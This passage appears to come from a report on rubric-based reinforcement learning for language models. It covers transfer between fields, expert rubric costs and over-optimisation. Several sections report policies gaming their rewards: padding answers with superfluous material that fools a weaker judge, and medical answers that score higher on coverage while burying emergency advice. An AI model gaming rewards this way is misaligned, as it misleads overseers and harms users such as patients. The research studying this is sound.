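The guidelines are the same for every task, so a developer could use them in a new field without consulting its experts. If the result held elsewhere, about half the benefit of training would require no extra work in each field. It may not hold everywhere. In the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, fixed generic criteria worked no better than a rating without a rubric. Those criteria named virtues, such as being correct and concise, while the guidelines for research plans made the judge search for faults that models often commit, such as vagueness. The quality of a plan also depends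 heavily on its design, whereas a single wrong fact can make a medical answer fail.

The experiment with parts removed measured gains but didn't test whether they transferred to another field. To test transfer, researchers could train one policy on medical goals with the guidelines alone and another on the same goals with the full rubrics, then compare them on machine learning goals. If both improved equally there, the medical criteria would have contributed nothing to the transfer.

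Training the policy to imitate reference solutions failed. The solutions met only 24.1% of the criteria, because Llama-4-Maverick had summarised the papers vaguely. The policy copied their style, down to the opening word, and ignored explicit requirements. Reinforcement learning did much better without showing the policy any good plans. Goel and colleagues suggest that it draws out a planning ability that the model already had. That would help to explain the transfer between fields, since a model already trained on text from many fields may mainly need to learn to use that knowledge.

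### A bad habit can carry over too

The same study shows over-optimisation. The judge's marks for the 30-billion-parameter policy rose throughout training, but after about step 120, marks from Claude 4 Sonnet, which was not used in training, stopped keeping pace. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have led the weaker judge to mark them too highly. Goel and colleagues therefore used the policy from step 100.

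Stopping early didn't remove the problem entirely. The weaker judge rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude rated them as less and less so. The human experts' answers on feasibility agreed with Claude. The medical policy was trained with the same weaker judge, so it may have carried a tendency toward needless complexity into the other fields along with its thoroughness.

Claude could serve as a check because it was stronger than the judge. A company training the strongest model available has no stronger model to use, and Goel and colleagues say human experts would have to do the checking.

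### From general chat to medical advice

In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between less similar domains, from everyday chat to difficult medical conversations. They trained three small models on about 2,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, then tested them on HealthBench-Hard, 1,000 of the harder conversations in HealthBench.

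A model wrote the training rubrics, and the method tests each proposed criterion with two comparisons. The first compares an answer that meets the criterion with a version edited to break it. The second compares the best answer the model can write that breaks the criterion with a version edited to meet it. The method keeps a criterion only if the answer that meets it wins both times.

For example, one candidate criterion for a question about prime numbers required at least two steps of reasoning. In the first comparison, the answer that met the criterion won because the edit had removed all the reasoning from the other answer. In the second, a correct one-step answer was just as good as its two-step version, so the criterion was dropped. This matters for transfer because a rubric with many unnecessary requirements can teach a policy to pad its answers.

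On HealthBench-Hard, the three models' average scores rose from 25.1 to 27.5, from 29.0 to 31.8 and from 35.7 to 37.7. The gains, in points, differed by type of criterion:

| Criteria about | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +3.5 | +5.4 | +3.3 |
| Communication | +3.8 | +4.7 | +2.8 |
| Following instructions | +2.2 | +2.3 | +2.1 |
| Awareness of context | +1.1 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
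| Accuracy | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

The models mostly gave more complete answers and communicated better, but accuracy hardly changed in two of the three. We would expect this if habits transferred, since practice on everyday requests can teach a model to cover the whole question but not the correct dose of a drug. The result isn't conclusive, because accuracy may be harder to improve. Training the same models on an equal number of medical rubrics would show whether accuracy rises more when the field matches.

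Length could also explain part of the gain in completeness, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Yang and colleagues report win rates with and without an adjustment for length on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests. The adjustment reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's gain from 19.3 points to 9.5 and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 8.5 to 3.9, so length accounted for about half of the apparent improvement in both. The adjustment made no such difference for Qwen3-4B. The HealthBench-Hard scores are not adjusted for length.

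Yang and colleagues trained each model with rubrics from five methods, and 14 of the 15 resulting policies improved on HealthBench-Hard. The exception, Qwen2.5-7B trained with a simple checklist method called TICK, fell from 29.0 to 28.7.

### Tests with an answer key

A multiple-choice test avoids the problem of graders who like thorough answers, because a longer explanation earns nothing if the final choice is wrong. Bhattarai and colleagues used tests of this kind. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions and rubrics that a model had derived from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, and then tested it on mathematics and science questions from other sources:

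| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main, graduate-level science | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA | 24.2% | 32.3% |

Bhattarai and colleagues expected the training to transfer behaviour rather than facts. Their rubrics reward precision, step-by-step justification and honesty about uncertainty, which are useful in many subjects. The larger gains on science only weakly support this view, because the training documents were also scientific and some of the benefit could have come from practice with the subject.

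The GPQA gains are also uncertain. Each question has four options, so the untrained model's score was no better than guessing. The model may have improved by learning to work through the options and commit to one, without understanding more science. The gain on GPQA Diamond is 16 more correct answers out of 198, from a single training run. Those questions are also part of GPQA Main, so the two rows largely repeat the same evidence.

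Bhattarai and colleagues also trained a version of the model to imitate answers drawn from the same documents, which could have been a good control. It scored 41.8% on held-out rubrics, compared with 26.1% for the untrained model and 71.7% for the policy trained by reinforcement learning. However, they didn't report its results on the four outside tests. If it had gained as much on GPQA as the reinforcement learning policy, exposure to scientific text would explain the transfer; otherwise, the rubric reward would.

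### Agents that finish the job

Studying agents, models that carry out tasks by using software, is another way to avoid relying on the graders' tastes, because a test can check whether the task got done. In *ADARUBRIC*, Ding (2026) had a model read a description of each type of task and list about five qualities to score, such as choosing the right software function or recovering from errors. A judge scored agents' attempts on these qualities. Ding then trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of better and worse attempts from one set of tasks and tested it on another.

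The tasks came from WebArena (using websites), ToolBench (combining online services) and AgentBench (code, operating systems and databases). The last column gives the gain from training on other tasks as a share of the gain from training on the same tasks:

| Tested on | Untrained | Trained on other tasks | Trained on the same tasks | Share of the gain that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.3% | 24.6% | 27.8% | 79% |
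| ToolBench | 18.4% | 31.2% | 37.8% | 66% |
| AgentBench | 15.2% | 32.7% | 34.1% | 93% |

The field bonus here is small, between 1.4 and 6.6 points. Better scoring also seems to help transfer. When Ding chose the pairs with Prometheus, an older judge with a fixed rubric, only 28% of the gain carried over from WebArena to ToolBench.

But part of any such gain comes from practice alone. Training on randomly paired WebArena attempts raised success on WebArena to 17.4%, a third of the full gain. Choosing the pairs with a generic rubric raised it to 19.1%, barely more. The generic rubrics scored helpfulness, fluency and safety, which have little to do with whether an agent completes a purchase. The guidelines for research plans were just as general but far more useful, so a general criterion evidently has to describe faults that occur in the work. Ding could have measured how much of the transfer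 came from the rubrics by also testing the random-pair policy on the other tasks.

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated customer-support department for a fictional seller of computer parts, with more than 2,500 records and 23 software tools. Experts wrote the tasks and rubrics. After one training pass through 1,000 tasks, the model GLM 4.6 met every criterion on 36.76% of held-out tasks, up from 25.37%. It also improved on three outside tests, by 4.5% on calling several software functions at once, 7.4% on customer service for a shop, and 6.8% on long tasks across many applications.

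The mistakes leading models made in this simulation help separate general habits from knowledge of the field. When a task asked GPT-5.2 for all November orders of a product, its search returned the maximum of ten results, which went back only to 18 November, and the model treated the list as complete. Learning to check for further pages would help an agent at any company, unlike learning this seller's refund rules.

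Mehta and colleagues credit the gains on outside tests to the realism of the environment and the experts' rubrics. They all work at Surge AI, which sells such training environments and benefits if customers believe that the skills transfer. The gains alone can't establish their cause, because any extended practice with software tools might have produced them. Training the same model for equally long in a simpler environment would test the claim.

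In a separate case study, Surge AI explains that held-out tasks from the same environment are poor evidence of transfer because they share its tools, grading programs and task templates. A policy that has learned to exploit these will also do well on the held-out tasks. After the company trained Qwen3.5-122B on office tasks, scores rose 17.3 points on held-out tasks but only 9.6, 5.3 and 3.5 points on three outside tests. The largest outside gain was on Toolathlon, a public test of long tasks. Surge gave its training collection the same name, so the two may be similar. Programs graded these tasks, so the study is evidence about policy transfer but not about experts' rubrics.

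It does give the clearest description of what an agent learned. The trained model began to run independent lookups in parallel and to finish its tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare four library reports with a catalogue and write a list of changes to a file. The untrained model gathered the right evidence but never wrote the file, while the trained model wrote it and checked its contents. The reward didn't specifically target either habit. Success on Toolathlon's finance tasks rose by 10.1 points, but much of that gain could come from finishing tasks, without learning any finance.

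### When thoroughness makes answers worse

In the evidence so far, thoroughness counts as an improvement. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that it can do harm even in the field where the policy learned it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum and scored its answers in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own rubric for each question, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for this person, for example by stating clearly that they need emergency care.

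After training, the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell on the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained 4-billion-parameter model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared more than 2,000 characters into the answer.

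The researchers traced the fall to the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria make up for a hard one. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item from the checklist, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. A policy could therefore drop the key advice, mention one more item and still earn a higher reward.

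Trained answers were about four times as long as untrained ones, but their length was a symptom of the drop in appropriateness rather than its cause. When the researchers halved the length limit, answers became 42% shorter and appropriateness barely recovered, to 27.1. A strong penalty for drifting away from the original model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage then rose only to 28.4, so the trained model had learned little.

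Despite this, the average over seven benchmarks in medicine, science, dialogue and writing rose from 39.2 to 45.6. The researchers trained a separate policy for each field and tested it in that field, so the increase is not evidence of transfer between fields. It does show that rubric training can raise scores in several fields, including the one where answers became less appropriate.

One of the seven results directly measures competence in the field. The medical policy's score on MedQA, a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, fell from 65.2 to 62.6, while the 8-billion-parameter version's score stayed level. Training on thousands of medical rubrics raised these policies' rubric scores without increasing their medical knowledge. If rubric training adds so little knowledge in its own field, it may have little to transfer to another.

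The researchers also scored all four fields on the same general questions, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. Compared with the untrained models, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The rubrics rewarded added material in all four fields, and the researchers don't know why only writing improved. A policy that learned from writing rubrics to elaborate might do badly in medicine, but the researchers didn't test any policy outside its own field.

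These results also depend on model judges, and the choice of judge can reverse a finding. In a comparison of 300 pairs of science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 pairs and the untrained model in 3, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained policy in 15 and the untrained model in 151. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, and only DeepSeek rated the added completeness as worth the length. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model. A cross-field gain reported with one set of judges could therefore shrink or disappear with another.

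### Grouping the criteria

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, keeps the substance of the criteria but changes how they combine into a score. A model sorts the criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as one requirement. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every part of that requirement. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care, regardless of what else the answer contains.

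On the lease rubric, the memo that got only the notice period wrong scored 0.64 under the weighted sum. Suppose the rubric instead groups the break clause with the notice period, worth 5 points each, and the missing guarantor with plain language, worth 3 and 1. The memo then loses all 10 points of the first group for its one error and scores 4/14, or 0.29.

In the earlier example, GRPO gave this memo an advantage of +0.3 because it beat two weaker attempts. With grouping, all three imperfect memos score 0.29 and get an advantage of about −0.6, while the perfect memo gets +1.7. The policy no longer learns to give the wrong notice period, or that finding the break clause is better than missing it. If none of the memos had been perfect, it would have learned nothing from the group.

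The experiments show both sides of this trade-off. The figures are for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

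ProRubric improves on the weighted sum in both columns, but it recovers less than two-fifths of the lost appropriateness. It still adds the group scores together, so a policy can gain by adding material, and its answers remained more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Putting all the criteria in a single group would remove that incentive, but then about two-thirds of the sets of attempts received identical rewards, which gave GRPO nothing to learn from. ProRubric also scored slightly lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly answers, where breadth is the aim. In medicine, a simple overall rating did about as well as ProRubric, so the benefit comes more from not rewarding each criterion separately than from how the criteria are grouped.

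A general criterion also helped in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which added a sentence to every rubric saying that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, and coverage didn't fall. The paper doesn't count this addition as part of its method, because the sentence covers nearly what the physicians' criteria test. But the sentence isn't specific to medicine, so a developer could use it in any field.

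A model trained to imitate highly rated answers did better still, scoring 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model, with coverage close to ProRubric's. These answers were the best of six attempts, whereas the research plans that ruined the small planning policy were vague summaries. But imitation lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's MedQA score by 5.7 points and the 8-billion-parameter model's GPQA Diamond score by 12 points. Training can evidently make a model's answers suit the reader better while reducing its knowledge, or at least how much of that knowledge appears in its answers.

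### Separating habits from competence

A developer could separate the two explanations with a few additions to an experiment like the one on research plans. Each would give a different result depending on what the policy had learned:

| Addition to the experiment | If habits transfer | If knowledge transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Put the general guidelines in the untrained model's instructions | Much of the gain appears without training | Little of it appears |
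| Train on the general guidelines alone | Gains in the new field are about as large | They are much smaller |
| Compare answers of equal length | Some of the gain may disappear | Most of it remains |
| Use a test with an answer key in the new field | Scores change little | Scores rise |
| Compare related and distant fields | Gains are similar in both | Gains are larger in related fields |

None of these is decisive alone. A good habit, such as checking a calculation, can raise scores on a test with an answer key, and useful knowledge sometimes takes more words to express. Comparing fields may be the most informative, because if a policy trained on medical papers has learned any science, it is more likely to improve in quantitative biology than in physics.

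Specialists in the new field would also have to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and rate accuracy separately from completeness. Otherwise they may reward thoroughness for its own sake, as model graders can. With 100 goals, three experts for each and 45 minutes per judgement, as in the machine learning study, the comparison would take 225 hours of specialists' time for every new field.

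## What does it cost to build scoring for a new field, and who can do it?

Scoring for a new field costs about $900,000 in expert pay if each of 2,000 tasks takes three hours of experts' time, and about $17 million if the tasks are as elaborate as an investment bank's. A leading AI company can afford the lower figure for hundreds of fields. Finding the right people and getting them to agree on what counts as good work can be harder than paying them.

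Checking whether an existing model's skills carry over costs much less. The comparison described above took 225 hours of specialists' time, which would cost about $34,000 at $150 an hour.

### How experts built the existing rubric sets

For HealthBench, OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals to write the law and finance questions and rubrics in *PRBench*. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 172 investment bankers on *BankerToolBench*, which has much larger tasks, such as building a spreadsheet that models a merger.

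| Rubric set | Experts | Tasks | Criteria | Criteria per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 | 5,000 | 48,562 | about 10 |
| PRBench | 182 | 1,100 | 19,356 | about 18 |
| BankerToolBench | 172 | 100 | about 15,000 | about 150 |

*ProfBench* (2025) has only 80 tasks, 20 each in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. Its developers say sets like this stay small because each task takes a long time and suitable professionals, such as physicists with industry experience, are hard to recruit. They report 7,347 response-criterion pairs, but this total counts each criterion once for every response it applies to, so it isn't comparable with the totals in the table.

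Hours are a better guide to cost than the number of experts. Bankers spent more than 5,700 hours on BankerToolBench, or 57 hours per finished task. Each banker who wrote a task started from an assignment they had completed at their own bank, wrote the request a senior colleague might send, and redid the work with the data available to the model. They then compared their files with an AI agent's and wrote the rubric. A second banker reviewed everything and sent it back until both were satisfied, and two more had to approve the result.

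Doing the assignment took five hours on average, less than a tenth of the total time. Most of the rest evidently went into criteria, review and revision, and some went into tasks that the reviewers never accepted. A developer who budgets only for the time a professional needs to do the assignment will therefore badly underestimate the cost.

PRBench used a lighter process. One expert wrote a question and 10 to 30 criteria, a second reviewed and edited them, and software checked that the criteria followed the rules. An independent expert later agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were valid, but this figure doesn't measure how many important criteria were missing.

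### Costs beyond writing the rubric

A training task has to be hard but possible. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI around the start of 2026, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that sell training tasks. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed on at least 2–3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. If it never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a second expert may have to check by solving it without seeing the answer. For a five-hour banking task, this check alone would cost $750 at $150 an hour.

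Tasks for agents also need software to run in. Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) puts the price of a working copy of a website at about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. Much of this software can be reused across fields, since lawyers and accountants both use email and spreadsheets, but the emails and spreadsheets in it have to be new for each field.

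Calibrating the judge is cheap by comparison, since a few hundred labelled examples may be enough. To test judges for PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts grade model responses on 101 tasks. If each expert graded one response per task and spent a minute on each criterion, the work would take about 59 hours and cost about $8,900 at $150 an hour. The GPT-4.1 judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.605 against 0.589). BankerToolBench's judge also agreed with bankers about as often as they agreed with each other (88.2% against 84.6%), although it had to open and check whole spreadsheets and presentations.

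The developer has to pay for much of this again as models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, because the model then has little left to learn from it. The replacements have to be harder, so they usually take experts longer to write. Brendan Foody is chief executive of Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. In a talk Sequoia Capital published as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he said he expects developers to need tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. At $150 an hour, paying someone to do a 100-hour task once would cost $15,000, not including the cost of writing the scoring criteria.

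Tasks also go out of date when the field changes. If a new law lengthens the notice period for a lease, a rubric with the old period will reward the wrong answer. Someone has to notice the change and find every affected criterion, even if no model has mastered the task.

### What experts earn

The highest advertised rates can be far above the average. In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) describes the same listings, gives a reported average of $110 an hour at Mercor, and notes that listings don't show how much work is available at those rates. An earlier column, Advisor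 Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), has an even higher figure in its title.

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that recruiting platforms advertise. On 4 December 2026, these medians ranged from $20 to $141 for law, from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing, and from $18 to $180 for finance and accounting. The rates probably differ partly because the platforms hire in different countries. These are advertised rates, and contractors may earn less if they can't get regular hours.

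Most of the public figures on volume come from Mercor. The company says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, as quoted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, an extract from a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. It also says it pays contractors more than $4 million a day, according to a New York Times report reprinted by The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Foody gives a figure of 2.5 million expert hours in a single quarter.

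These figures suggest that most of the work is part-time. Dividing 2.5 million hours by 13 weeks and 30,000 people gives 6.4 hours a week each. Using the daily payments and the $110 average instead gives about 8.5. Neither result is precise, because the figures come from different months, but both fit one reported example. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Melania Poonacha, a children's hospital doctor in San Francisco, does this work for ten hours a week.

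### An illustrative budget

Suppose a developer wants 2,000 tasks for a field, each task takes three expert hours to write and review, and experts earn $150 an hour:

2,000 tasks × 3 hours × $150 = $900,000

All three numbers are assumptions. The 2,000 tasks are in line with some training experiments, but nobody has shown how many a field needs. Foody describes a training run with 1,800 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, corporate law and consulting, so each profession may have had only about 600. Three hours is reasonable for a question with a short rubric but far too little for a banking assignment. The $150 hourly rate is above Mercor's reported average, and Foody uses it in his example of a ten-hour task that costs $1,500 in pay.

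The budget covers only experts' pay, not management, software, computing, replacement tasks or the supplier's profit. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, which would be $400,000 to $4 million for 2,000 tasks. Two founders said that a developer who wants exclusive use of the tasks pays four or five times as much as one who shares them with competitors.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* divides American work into the 923 occupations in O*NET, the US government's occupational database. At $900,000 each, building scoring for all of them would cost about $830 million. This total shows the scale of the cost but isn't a forecast, because many occupations involve manual work that a written rubric can't score, and a single occupation such as lawyer includes many fields with different standards.

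Large AI companies could afford this. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. They also cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The $830 million is about 4% of that.

The total number of expert hours wouldn't be an obstacle either. The budget requires about 5.5 million, or a little over two quarters of work at the rate Foody gives for Mercor. But many of Mercor's hours may come from occupations that already have plenty of tasks, and a developer who needs veterinary pathologists can't use software engineers instead.

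### When computing costs more than experts

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate how much a developer spends on computing for each task. They assume that an attempt will soon produce 500,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, and that a million tokens cost $15. One attempt therefore costs $7.50. With 64 attempts per task, the cost is:

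500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues use the price customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4 model because a company that trains on its own chips can't sell the same computing time to customers.

They work at Mechanize, which sells training tasks, so they have an interest in persuading developers to spend more on each one. Some of their assumptions also make computing look expensive. They take their figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek describes using 16 per question, which would reduce the cost to $120 per run and $600 over five runs. Using idle chips would also cost a developer less than the retail price of computing.

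Foody's figures give a lower estimate, based on an actual training run. He says training the open model GLM 4.7 on the 1,800 tasks cost about $500,000 in computing, or roughly $280 per task, and raised its corporate law score from 4.7% to 26.6%. If expert pay had been $1,500 per task, as in his separate example, the experts would have cost more than five times as much as the computing.

The table varies the hours and pay for a field with 2,000 tasks. It shows experts' share of the combined cost of expert pay and computing, first with the $2,400 estimate and then with computing at a tenth of that price:

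| Expert time per task | Expert cost per task | Expert cost per field | Experts' share, computing at $2,400 | Experts' share, computing at $240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour at $50 | $50 | $100,000 | 2% | 17% |
| 3 hours at $150 | $450 | $900,000 | 16% | 65% |
| 3 hours at $400 | $1,200 | $2.4 million | 33% | 83% |
| 10 hours at $150 | $1,500 | $3 million | 38% | 86% |
| 57 hours at $150 | $8,550 | $17.1 million | 78% | 97% |

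If computing costs $2,400 and experts are paid $150 an hour, expert time costs more than computing once a task takes more than 16 hours. At $400 an hour, the threshold is six hours. If computing falls to $240, the threshold at $150 an hour is 96 minutes, so cheaper computing makes expert time the main expense for almost any professional task.

Falling prices may not lower the computing bill by that much, because developers may also use more tokens. Erdil and colleagues reached $480 by assuming that attempts would become five times as long as the 100,000 tokens they were seeing in August 2025. If the price of a token fell to a fifth of its level over the same period, the two changes would cancel out. Longer professional tasks also tend to need more computing. On BankerToolBench, agents called the language model up to 539 times to complete one task.

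Computing costs also affect how carefully a developer should check each task. Suppose an extra hour of review costs $150 and lowers the share of faulty tasks from 20% to 10%. If computing costs $2,400 per task, the review saves an average of $240 per task in wasted computing, which is more than its cost. If computing costs $240 per task, the review saves only $24. It may still be worthwhile, because faulty tasks can also train bad habits into the model.

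Rapid progress raises experts' share of the cost, as cheaper computing does. If a model masters a task after two runs instead of five, the developer spends $960 on computing instead of $2,400 but still pays the full $450 for expert time. The expert cost per run rises from $90 to $225, and the developer needs a replacement task sooner.

### When the right experts are scarce

Higher pay can persuade more members of a profession to take part, but it can't quickly enlarge the profession. Suppose a profession has 500 people. The 6,000 hours in the illustrative budget would take 12 hours from each of them, or 240 hours each if only 25 agreed to help. At BankerToolBench's 57 hours per task, the budget's 2,000 tasks would take 228 hours from every member of the profession. A developer would have to use far fewer tasks, and might struggle to find reviewers who hadn't trained or worked with the task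 authors.

Experienced people can be scarce even in a large profession. The bankers who built BankerToolBench had a median of 2.8 years' experience, and only 1% were managing directors. Relying on junior bankers was reasonable for tasks they normally do, but they would be a poor choice to set standards for negotiating a merger, which they have mostly watched others do. A senior banker who earns far more from clients has little reason to spend a week writing tasks. High pay can buy some of a senior banker's time, which a developer could reserve for deciding which criteria matter most.

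Law and many other professions also differ by country. PRBench's 1,100 questions, all written by experts in English, cover 114 countries and territories, an average of fewer than ten each. That is broad coverage for a benchmark, but far too few questions to train a model in each country's law. Covering 100 legal systems at $900,000 each would cost $90 million for law alone. A developer could reduce the cost by having a model draft criteria from published statutes, one of the sources of what Chen and colleagues call knowledge-grounded rubrics, but local lawyers would still have to add what the courts expect in practice. A developer with enough money can hire them where lawyers are plentiful. A small legal system, or one whose lawyers work in a language with few speakers, has the same shortage of experts as a small profession.

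### Confidential work

Professionals generally can't hand over their clients' documents, however much a developer pays them, because they owe their clients confidentiality. BankerToolBench uses public company data instead of documents from live deals. Foody says Mercor's lawyers outline a scenario based on a real project, and models help fill in the emails and files.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of the feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, describes how much work this can take. Teams of professionals role-play a company and write a hundred or more documents about one project, such as a mining firm's plan to enter the data centre business. One worker recalled working on it 16 hours a day for several days.

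A developer can therefore pay experts to produce a good imitation of confidential work. The experts may not think to include the oddities of real files, such as an unexplained missing signature. The developer could get real files by working directly with a hospital or law firm, but would need legal permission and often clients' consent as well as a budget.

The industry also imposes secrecy on the experts. Contractors often don't know which company will use their work, and those who find out aren't allowed to tell their colleagues. This can make it harder for them to judge what the client needs. Developers could solve this problem at little direct cost by relaxing their own secrecy rules.

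### Disagreement about good work

Paying more experts reveals disagreement but doesn't settle it. The bankers working on BankerToolBench found different faults in the same files, their committees were slow to agree on criteria, and their rubrics varied widely between similar tasks. Lau and colleagues responded by giving the bankers criteria drafted by a model, templates for common task types, and a target weight for each category. Senior bankers' views of what mattered informed the target weights.

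This made the rubrics more consistent, but some of that consistency came from the project's rules rather than from bankers changing their minds. A different group of senior bankers might have chosen other weights. A developer can pay for enough opinions to find the majority view, but still has to decide whether a minority is wrong or follows another acceptable practice.

### Training a replacement

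Many contractors dislike helping to automate their own professions. In the feature translated by 凤凰网, an Emmy-winning documentary director compares the work to being handed a shovel to dig your own grave. Suppliers have still recruited tens of thousands of people, partly because many need the money. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates and full-time workers with side jobs.

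Pay most easily persuades reluctant people to take part when they have few alternatives. It may work less well in professions with secure, well-paid jobs, or where a professional body discourages its members from taking part. The people who agree may also differ from their colleagues. For example, someone who left a profession years ago can usually explain its basic standards but may not know how practice has changed.

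Developers may also get less expertise than they pay for when contractors are under pressure. The Verge and New York Magazine feature describes a retail specialist who had to write tasks that a model would fail. Her time limit fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the software that monitored her computer and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make the tasks harder, although the rules forbade it. Her client may therefore have received a model's judgement instead of the retail expertise it paid for.

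A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. More money helps if the developer spends it on longer time limits and better review instead of more tasks. The $900,000 budget allows only three hours to write and review each task. The retail specialist had more time than that for writing alone and still couldn't finish within the limit.

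## Should developers build field by field or rely on more general learning?

Developers should keep building scoring for the fields they want to serve until something more general can replace it. People disagree about how long that work will remain worthwhile. Companies that sell training tasks, and some laboratory researchers, expect each kind of work to need its own tasks and graders. Others expect enough varied training to produce a general problem-solver that would need little field-specific work to handle new fields. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the largest gains from models that learn on the job, as new employees do.

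### The case for covering each field

Ashvin Nair worked on OpenAI's reasoning models before moving to the coding company Cursor. In Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, he argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generalise beyond the kinds of tasks a model trains on, so developers have to bring economically useful tasks into training. He recommends designing the product and the model together. Mechanize adds in *Sweatshop data is over* that the bottleneck is now experts' tacit knowledge, which they use but can't fully state. The company wants experts to put that knowledge into training environments.

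Mechanize sells such environments, and Cursor trains models for its own product, so both gain if this view is right. But the research group Forethought also describes generalisation from reinforcement learning as "fairly limited" in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever called models' generalisation "inadequate", according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*. He suspects reinforcement learning or poor data selection may be the cause. If he is right, adding narrow tasks could make the problem worse.

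People who build tasks across fields consider what carries over from one task to another. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should draw on common skills, and a founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others. A developer choosing between two sets of legal tasks might therefore prefer the one that also teaches careful document review.

A laboratory could use its own records to test the claim that every field needs its own full set of expert tasks. It would count how many tasks each new field needed to reach the same standard. If the tenth field needed far fewer than the first, that would be evidence against the claim.

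### A return to expert systems?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares today's training data to expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that stored specialists' knowledge as hand-written rules. Experts now write examples of their reasoning instead, and developers train models to reproduce it. Millidge thinks covering every possible task this way would be extremely expensive and slow. The need for so much expert work also made him slightly more doubtful that models are close to learning as people do.

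The comparison with expert systems describes the labour well, because someone has to draw out what the expert knows, write it down and update it when practice changes. It is less accurate about the results. A rule about break clauses in an expert system could not improve its medical advice, whereas training a language model on one field's rubrics has raised scores in others, even if mostly by teaching general habits. A language model also starts with broad knowledge from text, so experts only have to correct and extend it.

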